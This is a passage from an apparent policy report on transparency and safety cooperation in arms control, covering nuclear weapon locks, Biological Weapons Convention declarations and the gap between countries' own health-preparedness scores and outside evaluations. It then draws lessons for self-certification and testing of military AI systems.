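The risk of teaching too much is consistent with all four outcomes. The Soviet Union and Russia had little to learn from American warheads, since their scientists had conducted 715 nuclear tests. China had more to learn, having conducted only about 45 tests to the United States' 1,054, as did Pakistan, which had tested only in 1998. The most complex safety techniques also tend to be the most closely tied to design secrets. For example, an expert cannot say much about how to make a warhead one-point safe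 without discussing how its explosive surrounds the nuclear core. Because complexity and proliferation risk tend to rise together, four cases are too few to separate their effects.

Details of the cases partly support Ding. Hecker and his colleagues saw wider scientific collaboration as a good way to build the trust needed for joint work on warhead safety, and Hecker reports that basic science had led to more sensitive subjects with the Russians, much as Ding describes. But the Chinese and American scientists were willing to build those ties, and politicians and officials in Washington were the first to restrict them. The lack of close contact resulted partly from political risk and the fear of espionage, so it cannot replace those factors as an explanation.

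The US refusal of China's request for PALs also fits poorly with Ding's argument. Agnew brought back a specific request when relations between the two countries were good, and officials cited a treaty, not the difficulty of explaining the device. PALs had become more sophisticated since 1962, so Ding could reply that China no longer wanted the simple version. But the United States could at least have described the principle, as it had to the Soviet Union.

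Ding's explanation seems most useful for predicting what happens after governments decide to help. Pakistan could use goggles and helicopters with some training, but safer warheads would have required its designers to talk openly with Americans. His argument is less persuasive about why governments decide to help.

### Whether safer weapons are more dangerous

Some critics oppose safety help because a state with safer weapons may deploy more of them, or deploy them in riskier places. The history of PALs gives this objection some support. Bellovin recounts that American generals came to accept the locks because the locks let them place nuclear weapons near the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. CSET similarly worries that cooperation on military AI safety could help a rival field reliable systems sooner.

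Safety help can still reduce the overall danger. If a lock cuts each weapon's yearly chance of unauthorised use by 90% and the state responds by deploying five times as many weapons, the total risk still falls by about half. It rises only if the state deploys more than ten times as many. But this calculation leaves out deliberate use. A commander whose locked weapons are about to fall into enemy hands may press for permission to fire them, and more weapons near the front would put more commanders in that position.

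The danger also depends on what the lock replaces. NATO's weapons were already in the field, so locks reduced an existing risk. Pakistan has reportedly kept its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. If a lock made its generals confident enough to keep the weapons assembled and ready, they would be giving up that separation for a perhaps weaker protection.

The other objection is that help rewards states for building nuclear weapons and signals to other states that they may do the same. Agnew, whom Ding quotes, disagreed: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this." His reasoning is convincing for a state that already has the bomb and will not give it up. A lock is also worth little compared with the cost of a nuclear programme, so few governments would build a bomb to obtain one. The signal is harder to dismiss, because other governments may notice that assistance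 replaced sanctions. A state could keep its help secret, as the United States did with Pakistan, but then nobody outside the two governments could judge whether it worked.

### What states could share about military AI

CSET suggests that the United States, China and Russia could explore a similar exchange for AI, covering failsafe mechanisms or algorithms that supervise other algorithms. Some of this would be shared publicly, as in the 1962 speech. For example, a government could publish the principle that a drone should stop attacking when it loses its radio link, and a rival could adopt the principle without any contact between engineers.

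Testing methods would probably be harder to share. An experienced tester knows which failures to look for and when a good result is suspicious, and much of that knowledge comes from trials of real weapons. If Ding is right, another country's testers would have to work with experienced ones to learn it. The experienced testers' governments might then worry that visitors who came to learn about safety would also learn other secrets, the same worry that stopped the Chinese laboratory exchange. Safety research may also improve a system's capabilities, which would make that worry stronger.

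Software is easier for a recipient to inspect than a warhead lock. Pakistan could not easily have checked an American PAL for a hidden switch, but a government that receives a safety tool as source code can read it, change it and run it on its own computers. Some suspicion would remain, because programmers can hide flaws in code too. The giver would also still know little about whether the recipient used the tool.

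Unofficial contacts may be the easiest place to begin. Thorpe, writing for NTI, describes a dialogue on nuclear security that American and Chinese experts have held since 2018, even when official channels were closed. Brandt and Hecker describe a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, in which experts from the two countries avoided most disputes over technology transfer by working on threats and requirements instead of equipment. They acted out terrorist attacks with radioactive material and discussed how each country might respond. AI testers could do the same with an imagined accident, such as a drone boat firing on the wrong ship, without either side describing a real weapon.

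## Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. In 1986 they also agreed to exchange information every year, at first about laboratories, unusual outbreaks, publications and contacts between scientists.

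These yearly declarations, or returns, are officially called confidence-building measures. They limit nothing, so they do not count as restraint under the earlier test for sorting rules. They are only partly about safety practice, since few of the questions concern accidents and most concern what a state is working on. Still, the same government makes both the promise and the return about the same laboratories.

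The convention has no inspectors. A member that doubts another's compliance can consult that country under Article V, and can ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Unlike civil nuclear reports, the yearly declarations do not go through peer review.

### Why the same laboratory can look protective or threatening

Article I bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A state may therefore keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

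Suppose army scientists want to know whether a vaccine protects soldiers against inhaled anthrax. They grow the bacteria, turn them into a fine mist and expose vaccinated animals to it. They also have to measure what dose kills an unvaccinated animal and how long the particles stay in the air, which a weapons designer would need to know too.

Safety equipment is just as ambiguous. Sealed rooms and filtered air keep a dangerous virus away from the neighbours, and they would also protect a team making weapons. A rival looking at such a laboratory cannot tell whether the government that built it is preparing for an epidemic or for a war.

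Scale used to help distinguish a weapons programme from a vaccine trial, because only the weapons programme needed large fermenters. Experts interviewed for *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) said that modern biotechnology has weakened this clue. Work that once required large amounts of a pathogen now needs much less, so a reader can infer less about what a laboratory could do from its floor space and staff numbers.

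### What the forms would reveal

States now fill in six forms and a cover page, on which they can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". They agreed on most of the content of these forms in 1991 and last changed it in 2011, when they dropped Form D, which covered contacts between scientists.

| Form | Subject | What a truthful answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | High-containment laboratories | Where a state can handle the most dangerous microbes, and who pays |
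| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes | Aims, budget, contractors and microbes studied |
| B | Unusual outbreaks | A possible leak or attack |
| C | Publication of research | How much the scientists keep secret |
| E | Laws and regulations | Whether the ban has force inside the country |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | Weapons expertise and buildings that the state may still have |
| G | Vaccine factories | Capacity to grow microbes in bulk |

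In part 1 of Form A, a state lists its maximum-containment (biosafety level 4) laboratories, which are used for work on viruses such as Ebola. For each one it gives the name, address and owner, the number and size of the sealed units, the general kind of work, and whether the defence ministry pays for any of it. By comparing declarations from several years, a reader could notice a new laboratory or a civilian one that had started to receive defence ministry funding.

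A state without a level 4 laboratory only has to indicate the highest level it has. This leaves a large gap, because scientists can work with anthrax and plague at lower levels. Several of Shearer's interviewees made this point, but also warned that listing every lower-level laboratory could be too difficult for a country with a large research sector.

Part 2, on biodefence, contains the most sensitive information. A state first declares whether it has a biodefence programme. If so, it summarises the programme's aims, main lines of research and funding, including work by contractors. For each main site, it reports the laboratory space at each containment level, the numbers of military and civilian staff, the policy on publishing results, the microbes studied and any outdoor tests with aerosols.

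Rivals could search the answers for mismatches, such as a large staff working on a disease that does not occur naturally in the country. But a country may study such a disease because it fears an attack. The transparency–security trade-off applies even to states that have kept the ban, because declaring which vaccines an army is still trying to develop reveals which ones it lacks.

Form F covers offensive and defensive programmes since 1946. A state gives the dates and summarises the work, including any production, testing, stockpiling and destruction of weapons. Britain and the United States could report their old offensive programmes with little risk, because both had ended them before the convention took effect. A state whose programme had continued after it joined would have to admit breaking the treaty.

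### Who files returns and who reads them

Shearer and colleagues note that for decades, until 2021, no more than half the members filed a return in any year. Participation has risen quickly since then. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of a series of reports from the negotiations, counts 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports that 108 of the 189 members had filed that year's return by 12 September 2025. The unit has a staff of about four and is the closest thing the convention has to a secretariat.

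Its head told a meeting in August 2025 that only 35 members had never filed, down from 62 in 2020, and that 63 had filed in each of the past six years (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). He credited the rise largely to training and outreach, most of it funded by voluntary contributions, and warned that the progress could reverse if the money stopped.

Most of these declarations are not public. Member states can read all of them, but each state decides whether to make its own public. Shearer and colleagues found that 31 of the 104 declarations they counted for 2023 were public. In August 2025 the public share was 35%.

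Few officials read the returns they do have access to. In late 2024 the support unit surveyed about 60 participants at a workshop for national officials who handle the convention. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 59% rarely or never did. The sample wasn't representative, but people who travel to a workshop on the subject are probably more interested than most of their colleagues. The unit reports only how many returns arrive, because it has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse them.

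Evidence on whether the returns are complete is weaker than evidence on how many there are. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations. Many worried about false or missing information, and several said that states share only what they want to. Interviewees thought a government was unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that readers could not find elsewhere. These are informed opinions. Calculating an error rate would require an independent list of each country's laboratories and programmes.

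Some errors are unintentional. Governments disagree about what counts as biodefence, translators choose different words for key terms, and in many countries the official who compiles the return cannot legally require other ministries to provide information. A laboratory might therefore be missing because it is part of a secret programme or because a ministry did not answer an email. No one is responsible for asking about omissions, so other states may never learn the reason.

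### The Soviet programme and Russia's 1992 declaration

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three governments that held its official texts. In the same years it was expanding a secret programme to make biological weapons. The work took place in military laboratories and in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

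In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept to that account for more than a decade.

The Soviet government had good reason to prevent such leaks, and it gained no weapon by lying about this one. It lied because the truth about the accident would have revealed the plant. This is a serious problem for the idea that states report more honestly on safety than on restraint, because a state that has secretly broken a limit may expose the breach if it reports an accident honestly.

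Members created the yearly returns partly because of suspicion over Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union took part from the start, in 1987, but disclosed no offensive work in its returns. The first forms had no direct question about offensive programmes, so the Soviet authorities could name a laboratory and describe its vaccine research while omitting the rest of its work.

Insiders eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts denied it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in detail.

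*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the convention's failure to detect the Soviet programme to its lack of verification and over-reliance on self-reporting. The lack of verification is the stronger explanation, because the programme had been running for more than a decade before any state had to file a declaration, and better forms alone would probably not have led the Soviet government to disclose it.

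In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, banned further offensive work and admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia then filed the new Form F, which covers past programmes, and acknowledged an offensive programme that had lasted from 1946 until March 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

American and British officials considered Russia's declaration badly incomplete, particularly about Biopreparat and the production of weapons agents. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to visit each other's sites. Experts toured some civilian facilities in 1993 and 1994, but the arrangement broke down before anyone from the West had seen the main Russian military laboratories. The United States has long complained that Russia's yearly declarations do not show whether it destroyed the old programme or converted it to peaceful use. Since 2021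 it has also accused Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Russia's 1992 declaration is the most important admission any state has made in its yearly returns. But the new government could blame its predecessor, and defectors had already revealed the main facts, so the declaration is weak evidence that yearly reporting leads states to disclose secrets. It did give other states an official text to compare with later Russian statements.

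### American projects missing from the returns

In September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects on biological weapons:

- The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs, to learn how well it worked. The tests used harmless substitutes for germs.
- The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do so without attracting attention. It too had produced only harmless substitutes.
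- The Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to recreate a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The United States had left these three projects out of its yearly declarations. American officials said the projects were defensive and consistent with the convention, because the country could not protect itself against weapons it did not understand. They also argued the details had to stay secret, since an enemy who learned what the tests found would know where American defences were weak.

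This justification is plausible for the anthrax strain, because a vaccine trial is a protective purpose and needs only small quantities. The Nevada factory is also easy to justify, because it made nothing that could hurt anyone.

The bomblet is a harder case because Article I allows germs for protective purposes but has no similar exception to its ban on weapons and delivery equipment. Critics concluded that a state may not build a germ bomb even to study it. Government lawyers replied that the purpose was defensive, and officials pointed out that the model lacked a fuse and other parts. On that view, the CIA had not designed equipment for hostile use. Some government officials also had doubts about the project.

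Whether or not the work was legal, leaving it out of the returns altogether is hard to justify. The exchange is meant to prevent suspicion, and a state could have mentioned that it was studying foreign weapons without giving the results. This is true even if, as an official might argue, the biodefence form covers only the main lines of research or the exchange is not legally binding. The omission also hurt the United States once reporters found the projects, because readers abroad had no earlier American statement to show that the purpose had been defensive from the beginning.

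The timing made this worse, because in July 2001 the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added legally binding declarations and visits to the convention. It argued that the measures would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets without catching violators. Under the protocol, inspectors might have asked to visit the contractors that worked on the secret projects. The negotiations ended that year.

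### Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme there. The accusation concerned a real American assistance programme, which operated under a 2005 agreement to help Ukraine detect outbreaks and keep dangerous microbes secure. The Pentagon had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites. The money came from the same family of programmes that had paid for blankets and fences for Russian warheads.

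Russia presented lists of pathogens, research contracts, and a US patent for releasing mosquitoes from a drone. It also cited orders to destroy samples at the start of the war as evidence of a cover-up. The World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens so that shelling could not release them. Destroying the samples was a sensible precaution, but scientists hiding weapons work would also have destroyed them.

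The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories worked on human and animal health, belonged to Ukraine and were not secret. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had no mandate or capacity to investigate.

Russia then used both of the convention's formal procedures. It called a consultative meeting of members under Article V, which took place in August and September 2022 and was only the second ever. The American and Ukrainian delegations answered Russia's questions at length. Most of the states that spoke rejected the accusations or found the answers satisfactory, while a few supported Russia. The meeting worked by consensus, so its report could record only that members had not agreed.

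In October 2022 Russia filed a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, which no member had done before. It proposed a commission of the council's fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

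Russia presented no convincing evidence of a weapons programme, but neither procedure produced a finding that would bind or embarrass it. A state with an honest record could not be officially cleared, and there was no formal penalty for making a baseless charge.

The dispute is now also about the design of the forms. Russia wants a new one for "military medical biological activities" that a state carries out on other countries' territory, and complained at the August 2025 meeting that nobody now reports them. The biodefence form already covers programmes under a state's jurisdiction or control anywhere, but it does leave a gap, because a Ukrainian laboratory with American equipment is under Ukraine's control. Several of Shearer's interviewees nevertheless thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared it would make ordinary health assistance look sinister. One was interested in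 the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously because it came from Russia.

### Visits by invitation

Some states have sought to supplement written declarations by inviting foreign experts into their laboratories. France proposed this form of peer review in 2011 and held a first exercise in Paris in December 2013. The Benelux countries, Germany and Morocco later organised their own. The host chooses the site and the date, shows visitors round, answers questions and usually publishes a report. Visitors may see the equipment and ask staff about their work, but they have no right to take samples or enter rooms the host keeps closed.

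Russia had accused the United States of developing biological weapons at the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, built with American money. In November 2018 Georgia invited experts from several countries to tour it. They reported wide access and found the work consistent with peaceful purposes. Russia declined its invitation and kept making the accusation.

A visit like this can persuade undecided governments, and it gives a laboratory's staff practice in explaining their work. But a host with a secret programme would not invite anyone to the building that housed it, so a clean report covers only the rooms the visitors saw. A government that gains from an accusation can also stay away, as the Lugar Center visit shows.

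According to CBW Events, some members see such visits as a distraction from legally binding verification, while others value them as a way to try out methods that a future verification system might use. At the August 2025 meeting, Switzerland complained that the draft text on transparency did not mention such voluntary exercises.

### Talks on strengthening the convention

In 2022 members set up a working group to propose improvements, including possible verification, which had been off the agenda for two decades. The group decides by consensus, and its progress has been uneven. The annual meeting in December 2025 could not agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records, and ended on the first of its three days. Russia's position caused the deadlock. According to CBW Events (2025),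 about a dozen delegations spoke near the end, and none explicitly supported that position.

The mood had improved by the following summer. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that, after the session of 17–21 August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft text. This agreement is less secure than the figure suggests, because any state can withdraw its agreement to a part if states fail to agree on the whole text. On the first day, some delegations refused to confirm in public what they had already accepted in informal talks.

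The open disputes include whether verification should be legally binding, how far new bodies should depend on consensus, and what to do about trade sanctions and export controls. Negotiators have agreed on the section about yearly declarations, which had held up the talks in February 2026, when CBW Events reported a disagreement over whether to list past proposals for changing the system. In August, Russia still wanted the text to require consideration of its form on overseas laboratories. A Peruvian diplomat brokered a paragraph that balanced changes to the forms against voluntary transparency measures, and all sides accepted it on the last day.

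The working group's final session will take place on 7–11 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 would then decide what to adopt. The draft would mostly set up mechanisms for advice and assistance, and would leave verification for another group to discuss further. The United States has also invited other countries to join an initiative to use AI to monitor the convention, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Software could cheaply translate and compare thousands of old declarations, but it would have more trouble with projects that states left out.

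### When defence and offence look alike

A completely accurate declaration can still fail to reassure its readers. If a state declares that its army exposes monkeys to anthrax, a friendly reader will assume the army is testing a vaccine, while a hostile reader will assume it is researching weapons. The declaration establishes where the work happens, but readers have only the state's own description of its purpose.

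Innocent states therefore have a reason to say less, because a full answer earns them little trust, may expose a weakness in their defences, and may give a rival material for an accusation. Their omissions then make it easier for a guilty state to hide. Suppose that one in twenty states with a biodefence programme also has a secret weapons programme, and that 60% of the guilty states and 30% of the innocent ones leave a project out of their returns. If a newspaper discovers an omission, the chance that the state is guilty rises from 5% to only about 10%. If just 3% of innocent states left a project out, the same discovery would raise it to about 51%.

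The United States left work it considered lawful out of its declarations, which made omissions by any country, including Russia, less suspicious. It could have included a short entry for each secret project, giving its purpose and legal basis but no results. It would have given up some secrecy but kept every country's declarations more useful.

The forms might also cover in more detail the steps at which defensive and offensive work diverge. A vaccine trial needs grams of anthrax and no bomb, so a state would find it harder to explain large stocks, industrial-scale drying equipment or work on munitions. Shearer's interviewees similarly preferred descriptions of research programmes to lists of floor space and publications. A violator could still lie, but it would have to invent a story that might not match its purchases, buildings and staff.

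Military AI has fewer such steps. A defence ministry may train software to attack its own networks or to command a swarm against its own air defences, and honestly call this a safety test. The amount of anthrax needed for a trial is far too small for a war, but an operator can copy the ministry's test software and use it against an enemy without scaling it up.

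## Countries' own health emergency scores against outside evaluations

Public health offers a better test of self-reporting than the yearly returns on biological weapons, which nobody can check against an independent list. Many countries have scored their own readiness for epidemics and also invited foreign experts to score it. The subject should also encourage honesty, because readiness for an epidemic threatens no other country, and an outbreak that one government fails to stop can spread to the rest.

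### How the two scores work

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states to rules on stopping the international spread of disease. Governments adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS virus had reached four continents and killed 774 people. These rules concern safety practice rather than restraint. Each state must build core capacities, such as laboratories that can identify a dangerous microbe and plans for handling an outbreak at an airport. It must also report regularly on its progress to the World Health Organization (WHO).

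From 2010 to 2017, governments answered a questionnaire with 256 questions, which produced a percentage score for each of 13 capacities. In 2018, WHO introduced a shorter form, which had 24 indicators at first and has had 35 since 2021. For each indicator, officials read descriptions of five levels and choose the one that fits their country. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* reports that in Sierra Leone, officials from several ministries meet for two or three days a year to discuss the evidence for each score and reach a consensus.

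The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 damaged confidence in self-assessment. As the virus threatened to spread beyond West Africa, WHO sent teams to see whether other countries were ready. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) gives the results for the Eastern Mediterranean region. Of the countries the teams visited there, 84% had reported emergency plans for their ports, airports and border crossings, but the teams found such plans in only 30%. All had reported a committee to coordinate the ministries involved, but the teams found one in only 25%. The teams used an Ebola checklist, so their questions weren't identical to those in the self-assessments. But there is little room for interpretation in whether a committee exists, unless a ministry counted one that never met.

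In February 2016, WHO and its partners approved a voluntary check called the Joint External Evaluation. It works in four steps:

1. A government asks WHO for an evaluation and scores itself using the evaluation's own, more detailed tool.
2. About 8 to 12 foreign experts visit for a week, go through those scores with local officials and inspect some sites.
3. The experts and their hosts agree on scores from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity), and on what to improve first.
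4. The results go into a report, which WHO normally posts online.

The external score is therefore not fully independent. Hosts might persuade the experts to give a higher score, which would make the country's yearly self-assessment look more accurate than it was. They might also be content with a low score, because donors use the reports to decide where help is needed.

### How far countries overstated their readiness

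*Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz, 2018) compared 32 countries' own health emergency scores with outside evaluations from the same year. The outside scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on the five-point scale.

In *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, WHO staff Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019) found a similar gap in scores for 2017. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, countries' self-scores averaged 75 and external scores averaged 56. The self-scores were higher for all 13 capacities, by 9 points for ports and airports and by 30 for the ability to respond to an emergency.

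Average scores from Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, show how the comparison works. Imagine a country that matches the averages exactly. In 2016 its officials give it 85 out of 100 for emergency response, and the foreign experts give it 2.5 out of 5. Dividing 85 by 20 turns the self-score into 4.25, so the gap is 1.75 levels, or 35 points out of 100. For trained staff, the officials' score of 63 becomes about 3.2, close to the experts' 2.9. (The averages come from 127 self-assessments and 74 external evaluations, so no real country need look like this.)

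This conversion probably makes the early gap look too small. The experts give level 1 to a country with no capacity, and multiplying by 20 turns that into 20 points instead of zero. If level 1 counted as zero and level 5 as 100, the experts' 2.5 for emergency response would become 37.5 points, and the gap would be 47.5.

The longest comparison, *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026), pairs 108 outside evaluations of 93 countries with each country's self-assessment from the same year. The self-scores were 13 points higher on average, but the gap shrank over time.

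| Period | Self-assessment form | Evaluations | Average excess of self-score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | Original questionnaire | 52 | 20 |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | First revised form | 31 | 8 |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | Second revised form | 3 | Too few to judge |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | Second revised form | 22 | 6 |

Over the whole period, the gap between countries' own scores and outside evaluations exceeded 20 points for early warning of outbreaks, emergency response and hospital infection control. By 2022–2023, the average difference was statistically significant for only 3 of 28 indicators. But with 22 evaluations, a moderate gap in a single indicator could easily go undetected.

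Kandel and colleagues had reported a faster improvement, with the gap falling to half a point in 2018, the first year of the new form. The later figure of 8 points for 2018–2020 suggests that their estimate was too optimistic. Both analyses are by staff of the organisation that designs the forms, which has an interest in showing that its revisions worked.

### Whether the gap reflects dishonesty

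A country can report honestly and still get two different scores, because the two tools have different requirements. Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, matched the 24 indicators on the 2018 self-assessment form with those in the external evaluation. Thirteen matched directly, and another ten covered the same subject, but the external version usually required more detail. For example, one self-assessment indicator on emergency communication corresponds to five external ones, including one on dealing with misinformation. Bishowkarma and colleagues add that officials may count a capacity because it exists, while visiting experts want to see it working.

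The drop from 20 points to 8 after WHO replaced the questionnaire supports this explanation, since governments had as much reason as before to look good. But the later figures also come largely from different countries than the earlier ones, because those 108 evaluations covered 93 countries and most countries appear only once. Officials had also learned that foreign experts might come and check their scores. Tsai and Turbat found that countries lowered their own scores between 2016 and 2017, while still using the old questionnaire. They suggest that the evaluations may have taught officials a stricter standard or discouraged them from exaggerating.

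Differences in timing explain little of the gap, because Bishowkarma and colleagues compared scores from the same year, and a country is unlikely to lose a fifth of its capacity in a few months. But timing may explain some of the recent agreement. If the experts visit in spring and the yearly form is due in winter, officials can copy the experts' scores. The two scores would then match, but this would not show how honestly other countries fill in the form without a visit.

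Random mistakes should make some countries look worse than they are. In 2017 the average error was upward for every capacity, so countries must have had some general tendency to overrate themselves, though it need not have been deliberate. For example, a health ministry that fills in the form without consulting the veterinary service may assume that the service's plans are in order.

Tsai and Turbat examined whether governments exaggerated on purpose. They expected smaller gaps in countries with strong civil liberties, where journalists and citizens can expose a false claim. Instead, countries with higher human development, a measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, had about three times the odds of a large gap. Once they took development into account, civil liberties made no significant difference. They conclude that experts in richer countries mostly interpreted the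 standards differently.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. A poor country that honestly gives itself a very low score can't have a large gap, because the experts can't score it much lower, and this could produce part of the pattern. Bishowkarma and colleagues, with more countries and years, found the same average gap of about 11 points in high-income and low-income countries, and 17 in lower-middle-income ones. Tsai and Turbat also noticed that some countries with few civil liberties gave themselves 100 on more than 80% of the items year after year, despite low development and few doctors and nurses. Exaggeration seems the most likely explanation for those scores.

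Other governments were frank about their gaps. By 2016, four years after the original deadline, only a third of states claimed to have all the capacities the regulations require.

The comparison also leaves out every country that never invited the experts. Razavi and colleagues note that few rich countries have invited them, and only two of the 108 evaluations took place in the Americas. A government that knows its scores are inflated has a reason to avoid an evaluation, so the true average gap may be larger. But governments that want aid have a reason to invite the experts and little reason to dispute lower scores, which could make the gap look larger than it is elsewhere.

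### Whether either score predicted the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers test whether preparedness scores, even accurate ones, predicted how well countries would do in an emergency. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 preparedness measures, including the external evaluations, with infection and fatality rates in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. After adjustment for conditions such as age, income and altitude, none of the measures had a meaningful association with either rate. Higher trust between citizens, higher trust in government and lower corruption were each associated with fewer infections.

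*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that countries with higher external scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, even after adjustment for wealth and access to health care. But these countries had more deaths from COVID-19 three months into the pandemic, and after a year there was no significant difference. Jain and colleagues point out that the evaluation mainly records whether a country has policies and systems, and doesn't test whether it can expand them fast enough for a pandemic. For example, a laboratory network that can confirm a few hundred cases of cholera may be overwhelmed by a million samples of a new virus.

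Countries' own scores have a mixed record of predicting how well they responded to COVID-19. *Learning from COVID-19*, a systematic review, found studies in which countries with higher self-scores had fewer cases and deaths, but concluded that a high score did not always lead to an effective response. *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19* (Satria and Tsai, 2025) found that higher self-scores in 80 countries were associated with a better "quality of life" in 2021 but not with better control of the virus. The quality-of-life measure included human development and happiness, which were already higher in rich countries before the pandemic, so the association is weak evidence that the self-scores measured readiness.

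Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the scores. They argue that a well-prepared country counts its dead more completely, which makes it look worse than a country that misses many deaths. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* supports this with its finding that countries with higher external scores reported more infections, while their fatality rate was no different. Stoto and colleagues also cite an analysis by Jorge Ledesma and others that used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. It found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, a separate preparedness ranking, had fewer excess deaths.

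Undercounting can't be the whole explanation, because Bollyky and colleagues also corrected for missing deaths and found no link. In Ledesma's analysis, the part of the index most strongly related to deaths covered government effectiveness and public confidence, not laboratories or emergency plans.

The more convincing defence is that the scores are meant to show a government what it lacks, not to forecast how it will perform. A country needs laboratories even if laboratories alone won't protect it. Stoto and colleagues add that countries can hold each other to a promise to build a laboratory, but not to a promise to have good leaders or trusting citizens. This is reasonable, but it means that a truthful score can show that a country has the equipment for an emergency without showing much about how well it will cope.

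### What the gap suggests for military AI

If defence ministries certified their own AI systems, they would probably overstate the results somewhat, even with no wish to deceive. In the first years of outside evaluation, health officials rated their own countries about a fifth of the scale higher than outside evaluators did, even though other countries wanted them to succeed. The gap was widest for emergency response, which is hard to judge until an emergency happens. A ministry's ability to regain control of a drone that no longer follows commands is also hard to judge in advance.

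In 2017 the correlation between countries' own health scores and the external ones was 0.59, so the self-scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in the external scores. Some countries had rated themselves accurately and others had not. Readers could not tell which from the self-scores alone, so they could not correct a ministry's claims by subtracting 20 points.

A form that describes several levels of readiness might help, instead of one that asks only whether a ministry has a procedure for recalling drones. At the lowest level, the ministry would have a written procedure. At the next, it would have tried the procedure with the radio link jammed, and at the highest, an office outside the programme would have watched the trial. But WHO could see that its new form had narrowed the gap between countries' own scores and external ones only because it had both to compare. Without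 external scores for military AI, more modest claims might mean that ministries had become more honest or that their systems had become worse.

The comparison with health is imperfect, since defence ministries' self-assessments could be less or more accurate than health scores. A country that admits to weak laboratories may receive money to improve them, while defence ministries have military reasons to hide their weaknesses and so a stronger motive to overstate. But defence ministries may also know their own systems better. A health score covers hospitals, farms, airports and several ministries across a whole country, so the officials who fill in the form can easily be wrong about some of them, whereas a weapons test office may be responsible for only a few dozen systems.

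The pandemic results suggest that defence ministries should report on exercises as well as procedures. WHO's monitoring already includes simulated emergencies and reviews after real ones. A defence ministry could stage a failure its operators had not rehearsed, such as a drone swarm that keeps flying after a recall order. It could then report how long the operators took to stop the swarm, though it could still leave out exercises that went badly.

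## Why military AI programmes may overstate their safety

The health officials overrated their own countries even though they had no enemy to deceive. A defence ministry that certifies its own AI has more people to impress and more to hide. This section focuses mainly on the United States because it publishes more than any other military power about how it tests weapons, including criticism from its own auditors. American faults are therefore easier to see than similar faults in China or Russia.

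### What an American certificate would attest

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The original aimed "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Under the directive, developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask its operator for instructions.

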